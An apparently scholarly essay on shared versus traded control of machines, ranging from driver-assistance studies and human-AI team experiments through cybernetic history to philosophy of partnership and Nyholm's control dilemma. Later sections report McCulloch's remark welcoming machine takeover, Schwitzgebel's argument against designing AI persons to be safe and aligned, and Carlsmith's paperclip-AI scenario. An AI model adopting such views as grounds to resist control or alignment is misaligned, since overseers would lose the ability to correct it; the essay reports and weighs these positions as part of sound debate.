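David Abbink and Joost de Winter, who wrote the 2022 driving paper with a third researcher, had debated each other in front of students for ten years. Abbink defends shared control, in which the driver and the car both apply force to the steering wheel. De Winter defends traded control, which for him includes emergency systems that take over from the driver.

Abbink argues that trading control works in aviation because airlines select and train their pilots and because pilots usually have time to react. Drivers have neither advantage. A driver who feels the car's steering all the time can notice its mistakes early and correct them without switching the automation off. He cites the five drivers who stayed on the road in Flemisch's experiment, but he wrongly calls the failure silent, since an alarm sounded. He also cites almost 400 crashes involving automated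 driving that carmakers reported in the United States between July 2021 and May 2022. That count means little unless it is compared with ordinary driving over the same distance.

De Winter replies that sharing brings small gains in tasks where the machine would do better alone. On a narrow simulated road, drivers strayed an average of 7.4 centimetres from the lane's centre with shared steering and 8.7 without it. They also drove faster with sharing, at 113 kilometres per hour instead of 106, which may have cancelled out the benefit. He responds to the horse comparison by noting that riding may be the most dangerous recreational activity.

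De Winter's best evidence comes from a simulator experiment on emergency steering by Bhardwaj and colleagues, in which a car had to avoid a pedestrian. Sometimes the automation steered correctly, and sometimes it steered into oncoming traffic. He uses the results to estimate how many collisions there would be in 1,000 emergencies if the automation were right in 99 percent of them. There would be 10 with the automation in sole charge, 55 with strong shared guidance, and 228 with weak shared guidance.

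The automation would be wrong in 10 of the 1,000 cases, so at least 45 of the 55 collisions, and at least 218 of the 228, would happen when it was steering correctly. In this experiment, then, drivers prevented few of the automation's mistakes and made many of their own. But the calculation covers only real emergencies, so it leaves out any crashes the system might cause by swerving when there is nothing to avoid. A driver with a hand on the wheel might prevent those.

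Abbink would exclude emergency systems from the debate because they do what no driver could do in the time available. De Winter calls this an attempt to define away a counterexample. Automatic emergency braking is a success for machine control, but it acts only in the last second before a crash, so its success does not show who should drive the rest of the time.

The third author, Sebastiaan Petermeijer, looks for common ground. He criticises De Winter for blaming nearly all accidents on human error, noting that the law holds drivers responsible for whatever happens while the car works as designed. He also warns that Abbink has little evidence that keeping their hands on the wheel keeps drivers attentive. In Petermeijer's own test-track study, a car passed too close to a parked one. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off, while those with shared control had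 to push against the wheel. Drivers preferred shared control, though both arrangements were likely to annoy them.

He concludes that the choice depends on how complex the surroundings are for the automation. Traded control suits simple settings, where the car can give plenty of notice before the driver has to take over. Mercedes-Benz's system for hands-off driving, for example, worked only on certain motorways at up to 60 kilometres per hour and gave drivers ten seconds to take over. Shared control suits moderately complex settings, where the car's limits are harder to predict. In a crowded city centre, the driver may have to do everything. De Winter and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and expect traded control to suit more settings as the technology improves. Abbink himself accepts traded control once carmakers are prepared to take responsibility for what the car does. The two sides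 therefore disagree more about how to reach the final arrangement than about what it should be.

### People working with AI

Drivers in the emergency-steering experiment made a good machine worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone looked for the same effect across many tasks in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). They analysed 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they used a standardised difference, which is roughly

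$$g = \frac{\text{average score of the combination} - \text{average score of the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). By that second comparison, they did worse in tasks that involved making a decision (−0.27). In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, they did slightly better (0.19), but the difference could have been due to chance.

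The result depended most on whether people or the AI did the task better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both (0.46), and where the AI was better, adding a person lowered the score (−0.54). In one experiment on telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, people got 55 percent right, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds, people got 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. To gain from a combination, people have to know when to trust the AI and when to overrule it, and they seem to judge this better in tasks they are good at.

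These experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so the AI in them was far weaker than today's. If the pattern holds, a person will lower the score on more tasks as AI improves. But in most of the experiments, the AI advised a person, who made the final decision. Hardly any tested a planned division of labour, in which each side does the part it does best.

Later studies suggest that results depend heavily on how people and machines work together. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than people who used other sources of their choice. Participants left out important details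 and sometimes ignored correct suggestions. A strong model can therefore lose most of its advantage when people consult it. The study does not show what an expert could add, because the participants were not doctors.

Dividing the work has gone better in breast cancer screening. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read the riskiest. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that this method detected 29 percent more cancers than the usual two readers per scan, with 44 percent less reading work. In a 2026 follow-up, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were diagnosed between screenings, compared with 1.76 under the usual method, enough to show that the new method was no worse. The trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists contributed.

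Recent evidence from driving gives De Winter's view more support. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them employees of the taxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles driven by its driverless taxis with human driving in the same cities. The taxis had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Nobody has tested the same cars with a person sharing the wheel, but that person would help only if they were right more often than wrong when they disagreed with the car. People still help when a car meets something it cannot interpret, such as an unusual road closure. The car can send a remote employee a request for advice, and it keeps control of the steering while it waits.

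## What are the historical and philosophical arguments for partnership?

Driving and flying are particular tasks, and experiments on them cannot show whether people should expect to share control of technology in general. Those who do expect it rely on two arguments, which Kelly tends to run together. The necessity argument goes like this:

1. Some systems have too many interacting parts, or change too fast, for anyone to follow.
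2. Nobody can command a system action by action without following what it does.
3. So nobody can command these systems, and people who want to use them have to settle for influence.

The benefit argument starts from a different place:

1. Machines meet conditions that their designers did not foresee.
2. A machine with some freedom can adapt to such conditions, while one that only carries out specified actions cannot.
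3. The adapted behaviour usually serves people better.
4. So people should leave machines some freedom, even where they could command every action.

The necessity argument concerns only what people are able to do, so it could be sound even if free machines performed badly. The benefit argument would fail in that case, but it can apply even to a machine simple enough to command. Ashby's law of requisite variety supports the necessity argument where a controller has too few responses for the disturbances it faces. The benefit argument needs evidence that the machine adapts in ways people want.

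### From the water clock to the steel mill

In *Out of Control*, Kelly draws on the history of self-regulating machines for both arguments. He begins with an old Chinese cart that was not self-regulating. Its gears kept the arm of a wooden figure pointing south whichever way the cart turned, but the driver still had to steer. He says the first truly automatic device was a water clock by Ktesibios, a barber in Alexandria in the third century BC. Water clocks ran slow as they emptied, because shallow water flows out under less pressure. Ktesibios placed a cone-shaped float under the inlet, which blocked it when the water rose and let more in when the water sank. Heron, also of Alexandria, later used floats in party novelties such as a wine goblet that refilled itself.

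In the 1620s the Dutch alchemist Cornelis Drebbel wanted to heat lead gently for a long time, in the hope of turning it into gold. He attached a tube of alcohol to his stove. As the alcohol warmed, it expanded and pushed mercury, which moved a rod that closed the stove's draught. When the stove cooled, the draught opened again. James Watt's governor for steam engines, from the late eighteenth century, has two lead balls on arms that hang from a spindle. The faster the engine turns the spindle, the further out the balls swing, and a linkage narrows the steam valve.

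By about 1860, ships had become so large that sailors could no longer move the rudder by hand. The French engineer Léon Farcot connected a small tiller to a powered rudder, with a linkage that fed the rudder's actual position back to the tiller. In 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, which presented feedback as a principle common to animals and machines.

Steelmakers soon found a use for it, according to an example that *Out of Control* takes from the French writer Pierre de Latil. They had tried for years to roll sheets of even thickness by regulating the speed of the rollers, the temperature of the steel, the pull on the sheet and several other factors, but correcting one factor upset the others. The solution was a gauge that measured the finished sheet and a motor that adjusted only the pull. This system compensated for worn rollers or uneven metal without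 anyone having to find out which had caused the problem.

| Device | What people stopped doing | What they gained | Who set the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ktesibios's clock | Tending the water | Even timekeeping | The clockmaker |
| Drebbel's stove | Adjusting the draught | Steady heat for long periods | The alchemist |
| Watt's governor | Working the steam valve | Safe use of a much stronger engine | The operator, who could adjust the governor |
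| Farcot's rudder | Moving the rudder by muscle | Command of larger ships | The helmsman, from moment to moment |
| The rolling mill | Correcting each factor separately | Even sheets from uneven metal | Whoever ordered the steel |

The rolling mill is Kelly's best evidence for the necessity argument, because skilled people had tried to command every factor and failed. The process was too complex for that, but they could still command the result, and they ended up with more control over the thickness than before. So "settle for influence" is the wrong description of what happened. For the method to work, the pull had to have enough room to compensate for everything else, and the correction had to arrive quickly enough not to overshoot.

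### Does the pattern continue?

Kelly concludes in *Out of Control* that automation is "a one-way shift from human control to automatic control". He expects letting go with dignity to be the main psychological task of the twenty-first century.

The last column of the table is a problem for this conclusion. In every case, a person chose the goal and the machine took over only the means. The history is a good reason to expect people to delegate more of the means, but it doesn't support Kelly's larger claim that creators must share their destiny with their creations, because nobody in it shared the choice of goals with a machine.

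Kelly describes an apparent exception to this pattern. A toilet cistern fills to whatever level someone sets with a knob. If a second mechanism senses the pressure in the supply pipe and turns the knob up for high pressure and down for low, he writes, the whole system is choosing its own goal. But somebody decided that high pressure should mean a full cistern, so a person still chooses the goal, one level up. Each further level does make that person's control over the water less direct, and a machine that learns may pick up aims that nobody wrote down, as the invented Mickey picked up his dislike of edges. None of the devices in the table could learn, so they are poor evidence about machines that can.

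The shift has not gone only one way. After the 737 MAX crashes, for example, Boeing gave its software less authority. Kelly also suggests, citing the historian Otto Mayr, that earlier engineers had the means to build regulated steam engines but could not bring themselves to give up control. But by Kelly's own account, steam engines had run for decades without Watt's governor, and Watt added it because his improved engine was so much more powerful. People seem to have given up control when controlling engines directly became too much work.

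### A governor that misses its target

Watt's governor could not keep an engine at a constant speed, though Kelly and many textbooks say it did. Weinberger (2025) explains why in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*. If a mill connects more looms to its engine, the engine needs more steam. The valve opens wider only if the governor's balls hang lower, and they hang lower only if the engine turns more slowly. So the engine has to settle at a lower speed than before.

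In a simplified formula for steady running, the turning force from the steam is

$$P_1 = k(\omega_r - \omega) + b$$

where *ω* is the engine's speed, *ω<sub>r</sub>* the speed people want, *k* the strength of the valve's response and *b* a fixed setting. At a steady speed, this force must equal the load. Say that people want 100 turns a minute, *k* is 2 and *b* is 40. With a load of 40, the engine runs at exactly 100. If the load rises to 60, the two sides balance only at 90. Raising *k* to 10 brings the speed up to 98, but no value of *k* brings it all the way back.

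The cruise control in a car does return to the chosen speed, because it also adds up past errors. While the car is too slow, the total keeps growing and the engine gets more fuel, so the car can settle only at the speed the driver chose. Engineers did not build controllers of this kind until the 1920s. Such a controller needs some record of its target, whereas Weinberger finds nothing inside Watt's governor that corresponds to a desired speed. The goal belonged entirely to the people in the mill, and the governor met it only approximately. This is a problem for Kelly, who credits even Ktesibios's float with a self.

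Weinberger's analysis also gives an unusually exact version of the benefit argument. The governor is good at matching the supply of steam to the load, but only because the speed is free to vary. If someone clamped the engine at one speed, the balls would stay at one height and the valve would stop responding to the looms. To control the match, people therefore have to leave the speed alone, but giving up control of one quantity is far less than giving up control of the engine.

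### Simondon's conductor

The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon generalised the benefit argument to all advanced machines. In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), he complains that his culture views machines in two contradictory ways, as lumps of matter that happen to be useful and as robots with hostile intentions that people must enslave before they rebel.

His alternative rests on the technical claim that full automation is a rather low grade of engineering. To make a machine run by itself, designers sacrifice many of the things it could have done. A better machine keeps "a certain margin of indetermination", by which he means that its operation is not wholly fixed in advance and can respond to outside information. The computers of the 1950s had such a margin. The same machine could extract cube roots or translate a simple text, because each program narrowed its possibilities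 for a different job.

Open machines of this kind need somebody to relate them to one another, and Simondon compares that person to the conductor of an orchestra. A conductor sets the tempo but adjusts it to what the musicians play, and the musicians affect one another through the conductor. Simondon concludes that people should work among their machines instead of overseeing them like slaves. He objects just as strongly to people serving machines, and writes that someone who dreams of a machine to think and will in his place "abdicates in favour of it". According to Barthélémy (2012), in *Fifty Key Terms in the Works of Gilbert Simondon*, Simondon held that a worker reduced to a machine's assistant has sunk below a craftsman with tools, and that the remedy was to liberate machines rather than condemn them. The A320 pilots made a similar complaint when they joked that their only job was to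 feed the dog.

The comparison with an orchestra implies more equality than Simondon believed in, because musicians can walk out. Alombert (2024), in *La question de la technique chez Gilbert Simondon*, reprints a passage in which Simondon places the machine above a tool but below a slave, because a slave can revolt. A machine can break down in ways that look like madness, but revolting means adopting new ends, which he thought no machine could do. However well it adapts, its purpose is set beforehand. His reason was that a machine's structure fixes what kinds of information it can take in, so nothing it learns ever forces it to rebuild itself.

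Neural networks fit that description less well than the machines Simondon knew because training changes their connections, though people still choose the training target. His partnership is with a machine that cannot want to leave it, so if a machine could change its own goals, he would lose his reason for treating rebellion as a fantasy.

Simondon also drew an argument against close control from living things. In *Culture and technics* (1965), he contrasts a farmer who prepares the soil and lets plants grow by their own powers with a breeder or grafter who works on the organism itself. The second approach produces organisms that depend on people, such as grafted roses, which die without a gardener, and racing dogs, which need constant care. This favours steering through the environment, as the signs on the Mexico City metro did. But he saw that changes to the environment take effect slowly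 and over a wide area. For example, cutting down trees for firewood changes the pattern of rainfall a century later.

### Bloch's alliance with nature

The German Marxist Ernst Bloch wanted people to become partners with nature. In *The Principle of Hope*, published in the 1950s, he called for an *Allianztechnik*, a technology of alliance, that would cooperate with nature's own productivity and bring out possibilities still dormant in it. *Ernst Bloch as a Philosopher of Praxis* (Rehmann, 2020) quotes his line that technology so far stands in nature "like an army of occupation in enemy territory", meaning that it can control nature without understanding it. Bloch did not think engineers could create a technology of alliance alone, because people would first have to stop exploiting one another.

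An alliance needs two parties, and Bloch describes nature as a kind of subject with a drive of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ernst Bloch* notes, with reference to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that this view is open to the charge of anthropomorphism. Hans Jonas, who wrote on responsibility for the effects of technology, rejected the alliance altogether and, according to an article from the Fondation Gabriel Péri, saw Bloch's utopia as religious hope in secular form. Bloch also weakened his case by supporting nuclear power without, as Rehmann points out, considering where the waste would go.

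A shepherd relies on the tendency of sheep to flock without having to suppose that they want to be in the pen. Bloch's advice to learn how nature works before using force is equally good if nature is not a subject, but it is then advice about guidance and no longer describes an alliance.

### Symbiosis and two associates

A computer is a more promising partner than a river, because people can build it to respond to them. In 1960 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed "man-computer symbiosis", which he defined as "cooperative interaction between men and electronic computers" (quoted by Dubberly Design Office). He compared it to the relationship between the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the wasp, whose larvae feed inside the fig.

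Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He looked things up, calculated and plotted graphs, and then often saw the answer within seconds. So he proposed that people should set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. This is the form of the benefit argument that is easiest to test by experiment. It depends on each side being better at something, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person lowered the score where the AI was better alone. Licklider himself expected machines to outdo the brain eventually at most kinds of thinking, and guessed that the symbiosis might last ten years or 500.

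The architect Nicholas Negroponte, who later co-founded the MIT Media Lab, went further than Licklider, whose idea of partnership does not require the computer to have desires. In *The Architecture Machine* (1970), Negroponte wanted designer and computer to be "two associates that have a potential and a desire for self-improvement", not master and slave. Describing the computer as having a stake in the work raises the question of where the partners' goals come from, which Dubberly Design Office asks about more recent models of teamwork between people and machines. Most professional work includes agreeing on the goal. The cybernetician Gordon Pask, who contributed to a later book of Negroponte's, distinguished conversations about goals from conversations about means.

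Design shows how a machine might take part in the first sort of conversation. A client wants large windows and cool rooms, a program calculates that the two conflict, and the client decides that staying cool matters more than the view. The program has changed the client's goal without having any goals or desires of its own. This is more influence over goals than anything in Kelly's history provides.

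### Acting with the world

The sociologist of science Andrew Pickering thinks people have been in partnerships like this all along. In *The Mangle of Practice* (1995), he describes laboratory work as a "dance of agency". Scientists set up an apparatus, stand back to see what it does, and then revise the apparatus and often their own aims. *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010) traces a similar attitude in Ashby and other British cyberneticians. His latest book, *Acting with the World* (2025), distinguishes acting *on* the world, to dominate it, from acting *with* it, which means finding out what it will do and adapting.

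Pickering has used the Colorado River as an example. Glen Canyon Dam traps the sand that once formed beaches in the Grand Canyon. In 1996 the dam's operators released an artificial flood for a week to see whether the river would rebuild the beaches. It did, but much of the new sand soon washed away, so operators timed later floods to follow storms that had carried fresh sand in from the tributaries. Nobody could have specified where each grain would settle, and the operators changed their plan after seeing what the river did.

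The example is a good one for guidance, but it depends on a dam, which is itself domination on a very large scale. The operators could experiment because the dam had gates and because a disappointing flood did little lasting damage. Pickering's general claim that the world always acts back would also apply to a carpenter using a hammer, so it gives no reason to treat a self-organising system differently.

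### Is partnership a polite word for surrender?

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul would have distrusted these arguments for partnership. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he used "technique" for any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, whether in factories, offices or propaganda. He argued that once such a method exists, people no longer really choose it, because its efficiency determines that they will adopt it. Each method also causes problems that require further methods, and people stay involved mostly to record the results.

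Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, gave a more careful version in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He thought that people drift, rather than that machines had taken over, and that large systems change human ends to fit the available means, which he called "reverse adaptation". An electricity company that has built big power stations, for instance, may promote electric heating, lobby its regulators and warn of shortages until demand matches what it can supply, even though its customers choose their heating freely. This is a serious objection to the reassurance that people still set the goal, because that matters little if the system has shaped what they want.

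Kelly's own language strengthens the suspicion. He describes an irreversible transfer that people must accept with dignity, which sounds like a surrender. He calls his book an update on cybernetics, and *Out of Control* quotes Warren McCulloch, one of the founders of that field, saying that he saw no reason why machines that could have more fun than people "shouldn't take over, enslave us, quite happily". McCulloch liked to provoke, but believing that people and machines are akin evidently does not commit anyone to keeping people in charge.

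Simondon answered talk of threatening machines by saying that no educated person would credit the figures in a painting with a will. That does not address the argument of Ellul or Winner, who blame an arrangement of companies, methods and habits, which can do harm without machines having a will. Simondon also openly disagrees with them about reverse adaptation, and hopes for much the same process that Winner fears. In *Culture and technics* he argues that the greatest technical works create the needs that justify them. Engineers built the Eiffel Tower for an exhibition, and it later became indispensable for broadcasting. He thought that holding technology to existing values would halt human evolution. Whether the new needs make people's lives better has to be settled case by case.

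A defender of co-control has better replies. Ellul's claim is too strong, since governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although they were cheap and worked very well in refrigerators. Ellul could say that other techniques replaced them, but people had still rejected an efficient technique for a reason other than efficiency. And if technology does escape all direction, command has failed too, so this is no argument for going back to it. Winner himself proposed that people disconnect or dismantle some systems for a time to learn what they had come to depend on, which would make no sense if they had lost the power to do it.

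His proposal also implies that a relationship is a partnership only while people can change its goal or leave it without losing more than they can bear. The traffic lights in Lucerne meet this condition because the city tried them on one street and then decided to keep them. Kelly's example of Disney does not, because the company cannot afford to drop its star. The critics are therefore right about the case Kelly chose to introduce the idea.

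### Impossible, or only unwise?

The necessity argument comes closest to showing that command is impossible, but only for systems of a certain size and speed, and people could choose to build smaller or slower ones. It also applies to a system's parts but not always to the result they produce, as the steelmakers found. Pickering's argument covers every system but shows only that no command is ever complete, which a crane operator could accept without working any differently.

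Simondon, Licklider and Negroponte all assume that people can command machines, but argue that they lose something by doing so. Simondon, for example, objects to what designers sacrifice to make a machine automatic. Bloch's comparison of technology to an occupying army also implies that command works, since the army does hold its territory. These arguments depend on what a particular machine can do, so they can become stronger or weaker as machines change, and Licklider expected his to stop applying.

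Watt's governor belongs in neither group. People can hold an engine at one speed with enough effort, or have a governor match steam to load, but they cannot do both at once with Watt's mechanism.

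## Can a machine be a partner, and is complete control over it always good?

Negroponte wanted a computer that would be his associate and have desires of its own, while Simondon ranked machines below slaves because a slave can revolt. Engineers routinely call robots and AI systems "teammates" or "partners" without settling what makes something a partner. In *Interacting with Machines*, the philosophers Schmidt and Loidolt (2023) try to establish when such words fit.

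### What does partnership require?

Something can act on its own without being a partner, as a badger does. Schmidt and Loidolt therefore ask whether the machine and the person share a goal, and whether people have worked out in advance everything the machine may do.

In coordination, each side pursues its own goal and adjusts to the other, as when a robot vacuum cleaner keeps its distance from the cat. In collaboration, they share a goal set by a person, and people have programmed all of the machine's behaviour. In cooperation, they also share a goal set by a person, but the machine learns some of its behaviour.

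To illustrate cooperation, Schmidt and Loidolt imagine a solar-powered rover on an unknown planet. It keeps taking winding routes through the shadow of a mountain. When the scientists try to steer it into the sun, it warns them that the sunny route is a poor one, and they let it carry on. Months later they discover that unknown energy fields in the sunlit area would have drained its power. Schmidt and Loidolt call the rover a partner in a weak sense, because the discovery depended on its detours, although only the scientists could understand what it had found.

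A partner in the strong sense must also be capable of joint commitment, which the philosopher Margaret Gilbert explains with two people out for a walk together. If one walks off without a word, the other has a right to complain, because neither can call off the walk alone. Schmidt and Loidolt add a condition based on Kant, that partners treat each other as ends at least some of the time, and never purely as tools. This is why someone can be betrayed by a partner but not by a hammer. They conclude that strong partnership requires consciousness on both sides, and they would rather people called a machine reliable than said they trusted it.

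The table applies these distinctions to a horse, an autopilot and a current AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing a program.

| | Coordination | Cooperation | Joint commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | Yes. Horse and rider constantly adjust to each other. | Partly. The rider cannot foresee all that the horse will do, but the horse may not share the rider's goal. | No. It cannot make an agreement, though a rider can wrong it. |
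| Autopilot | Only in a thin sense. It reacts to the pilot but has no separate goal. | No. Engineers specified its behaviour, so this is collaboration. | No. |
| AI agent | Yes, if it adjusts to other work its user is doing. | Yes. The user sets the goal, and nobody programmed each step. | Doubtful. It can promise to finish a job, but nobody knows whether it experiences anything. |

The AI agent is better than the horse at taking on a goal described to it. But the horse can suffer if the ride goes badly, and nobody knows whether the same is true of the agent. Human partners who understand a goal usually also have something at stake, so people may assume the same of a machine that understands one.

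In a chapter for a 2026 collection that Nyholm co-edited, Conitzer shows how a helper without that stake might behave. He imagines people who devote themselves to supporting ants. When the ants start dying in large numbers, the people do not know whether this calls for a response. They continue their tasks and are not especially troubled as the colonies collapse.

Schmidt and Loidolt are less clear about whether a horse can be a partner. They say that people can partner with children and working animals, and they reject full Kantian autonomy as too high a bar. Yet their conclusion restricts strict partnership to conscious agents that are "in fact, human-like". If a plough horse counts, the crucial condition is that a partner can be an end in itself, and it need not be able to make promises. Their firmest claim, which holds either way, is that experiencing a machine as a partner does not make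 it one, because partnership depends on what both parties are.

Co-control requires much less than this. Both sides have to shape what happens, but they can do that through coordination alone. Kelly uses "partnership" as a near-synonym for co-control, so he suggests a relationship his examples do not need.

### Nyholm's new control problem

Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, asks whether there is something wrong with wanting complete control over a robot in human form. If a robot is only a tool, it may seem obvious that people should have as much control over it as possible. When Elon Musk presented plans for a humanoid robot in August 2021, he promised that it would be friendly, slow enough to outrun and weak enough to overpower.

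For Nyholm, people have the most control over something when they understand it, can monitor it, and can steer, change or stop it, when it follows their wishes, and when all this holds in a wide range of circumstances. Even for a plain tool, direct control can be unsafe. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a self-driving car obeys a passenger who tells it to stop in the middle of a motorway. But Nyholm is mainly interested in whether control can be good or bad in itself, apart from its results. His argument goes like this:

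1. Control over oneself is good in itself, or part of things that are, such as virtue and dignity.
2. Control over another adult is bad in itself, as slavery shows most clearly.
3. Some AI systems extend the agency of the people who use them, so controlling those systems is a form of self-control.
4. Other machines might be persons, or might represent persons.
5. So control over the systems in step 3 can be good in itself, but complete control over those in step 4 may be ethically problematic.

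A hospital that keeps its diagnostic software under control would be an example of step 3. Step 4 leads to what he calls the control dilemma, because giving up control of such a machine may be unsafe and keeping control may be wrong.

Nyholm doubts that robots will ever be persons, so in practice his case depends on what they represent. The Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro has built Erica, a robot that looks like a woman. On Nyholm's view, complete control over Erica would symbolise control over a woman even if Erica feels nothing. Ishiguro has also built a robot copy of himself, and when he controls it, that seems closer to self-control. It would be more disturbing if someone else bought and controlled a robot copy of you.

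Nyholm advises engineers not to build humanoid robots unless they have a strong reason to, as they may with Kaspar, a therapy robot for autistic children. If they do build one, he argues, people should control it in a way that acknowledges that controlling real people is wrong.

### Is it always wrong to control another person?

The philosopher Daniela Vacek replied that nobody wants complete control over machines or people. A jealous man may want to decide what his partner wears and whom she meets, but not how often she blinks or how much cereal she eats. Complete control over an AI system would also defeat its purpose, because people would have to make all the decisions themselves. Vacek suggests talking about "considerable" control instead, but accepts that Nyholm's dilemma arises for that too.

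Control can also be a power that people hold without using it. The political philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Nyholm cites, argues that a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. A machine's owner might be able to erase its memories, rewrite its goals or switch it off, even without managing what it does day to day, and no slave owner had that much power. So something close to complete control may be more achievable over machines than over people, although nobody yet understands neural networks well enough to control them completely.

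Vacek's other objection is stronger. She argues that considerable control over another person is often acceptable and sometimes a duty. Parents, teachers, employers, generals and heads of research teams have to direct others in order to do their own jobs properly, and may have to answer for what those others do. Their control has limits. A teacher can stop a pupil smoking in the classroom but cannot make him befriend a classmate he dislikes, and an employer has no say over an employee's religion. But if controlling a person is often acceptable, a robot's resemblance to a person is not enough to make controlling it wrong.

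Puppetry supports her view, because a puppet represents a person and the puppeteer controls its every movement, yet nobody objects to puppet shows. Whether control is objectionable depends on the relationship it represents. A humanoid receptionist that takes instructions represents an employee, but one that cowers when its owner raises a hand represents a victim, and Nyholm's discomfort seems justified in that case. He mentions the philosopher Robert Sparrow's similar argument that sex with a robot that appears not to consent represents rape.

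Nyholm's second step is therefore too broad, though he allows for control over children and animals. But Vacek's examples don't show that control over a robot that really was a person would be acceptable. Employees can resign, children grow up, and a head of department has no authority at home. A robot sold as a product would have none of these protections unless somebody gave them to it. Vacek leaves open whether its owner would be more like a reasonable employer or a toxic partner, which depends on whether the control is limited to a role and whether the robot can leave.

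### For the machine's sake or for the controller's

People might limit their control over machines for two reasons. The first is concern for the machine, which makes sense only if it has moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake. The second is concern about the habits of the person in control, which could matter even if the machine has no inner life.

A lifelike robot might feel nothing, while a grey box in a basement might have a mind as rich as a human being's. Someone who bullied the robot wouldn't harm it, but may get used to treating human-looking things badly. Mistreating the box would wrong it, even if the person picked up no habit that carried over to people. Nyholm's advice to avoid the human form would help with the robot, but it could make things worse for the box because people might fail to notice that it mattered.

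Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) discuss a policy of designing AI systems so that people react to them in ways that fit the systems' actual moral status. Under this policy, designers should avoid making a machine that feels nothing seem worth grieving for, or making one that matters morally look like ordinary equipment. The policy is hard to apply when nobody knows a system's status. Schwitzgebel and Sebo also worry that giving a system humanlike or mammal-like features would reinforce the prejudice that only creatures with such features matter morally.

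Kant argued that people who are cruel to animals form a habit of it and become hard towards other people. A reader's comment on *why care about ai personhood* similarly claims that people will diminish themselves if they pretend that the minds they build deserve no consideration. Vacek raises the possibility that someone who controls a humanoid robot will try to control the people around them. That is a question for psychologists, and the long dispute over violent video games suggests that it will be hard to settle. Even if the claim is true, it is a better reason for good manners than for giving up control, because an owner can speak to a robot politely and still switch it off.

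Concern for the machine could require much more. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, uses the example of Klara, the artificial friend in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara's designers made her completely devoted to a girl, Josie, and she would gladly die to make Josie's life even modestly better. At the end of the novel, she stands in a junkyard, looking back contentedly on her years of service.

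Klara has no complaint, so an objection to her treatment can't rest on her being unhappy. Schwitzgebel bases his objection on self-respect. He calls an AI system safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. A person with proper self-respect would be neither, because they will sometimes put their own interests first. He concludes that, in general, nobody should design AI persons to be safe and aligned. His conclusion conflicts with the safety argument for keeping control of powerful systems.

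The philosopher Pruss (2026) goes further and argues that it is wrong to design a digital person at all. He reasons that people make artefacts to serve their purposes, and that making a person for a purpose uses that person as a mere means. He thinks this holds even if the purpose is for the AI to live its own free life. One obvious objection is that many parents also have children for a purpose, such as company or an heir. Pruss's better argument is that a designer also chooses the basic purposes of the person's life, which parents cannot do. Sharing control afterwards would not undo that choice, so his argument is against building such machines.

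### How to treat minds unlike ours

People may build them anyway, perhaps without knowing it. In a series of essays called *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how agents with different values should treat one another when some of them may be dangerous. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental work.)

Carlsmith (2024), in *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, compares two documentaries. In one, the filmmaker Craig Foster dives every day to visit a wild octopus. She is wary at first, but one day he moves his hand slightly towards her, and she reaches out and touches it. In the other, Timothy Treadwell spends thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and refuses to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell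 was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, and he wants people to be able to see AI systems that way too, not only as tools or competitors. Treadwell's mistake was to expect the bears to return his regard. A fence would hardly have affected the bears, so he could have used one and still respected them.

In a lecture at Stanford in October 2024, Carlsmith explained why people who worry about AI are drawn towards extreme control. They don't trust nature or intelligence to produce good outcomes on their own. On this view, the future will go well by a person's standards only if someone who shares their values steers it, so anyone with different values starts to look like a threat. Carlsmith finds much of this plausible, but points out that it applies to other people as well as to machines. Taken to its extreme, the reasoning would justify trampling on people with different values and dictating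 the values of future generations. He adds that developers already shape the values of AI systems using methods that would be unacceptable on humans.

Carlsmith's alternative, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, draws on ordinary liberal tolerance. He starts from a standard thought experiment about an AI that wants only paperclips and kills everyone to make more of them. He then imagines humans who also love paperclips but are kind and law-abiding, and who fill their own garages with them. Most people would leave these paperclip lovers alone. So people object to the AI mainly because it kills and steals, and much less because it has odd tastes.

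In a harder case, these people grow richer by honest work until they own most of the future's resources and turn nearly all of them into paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is a different kind of problem from an invasion and does not justify the same use of force. Others may compete with the paperclip lovers within the rules.

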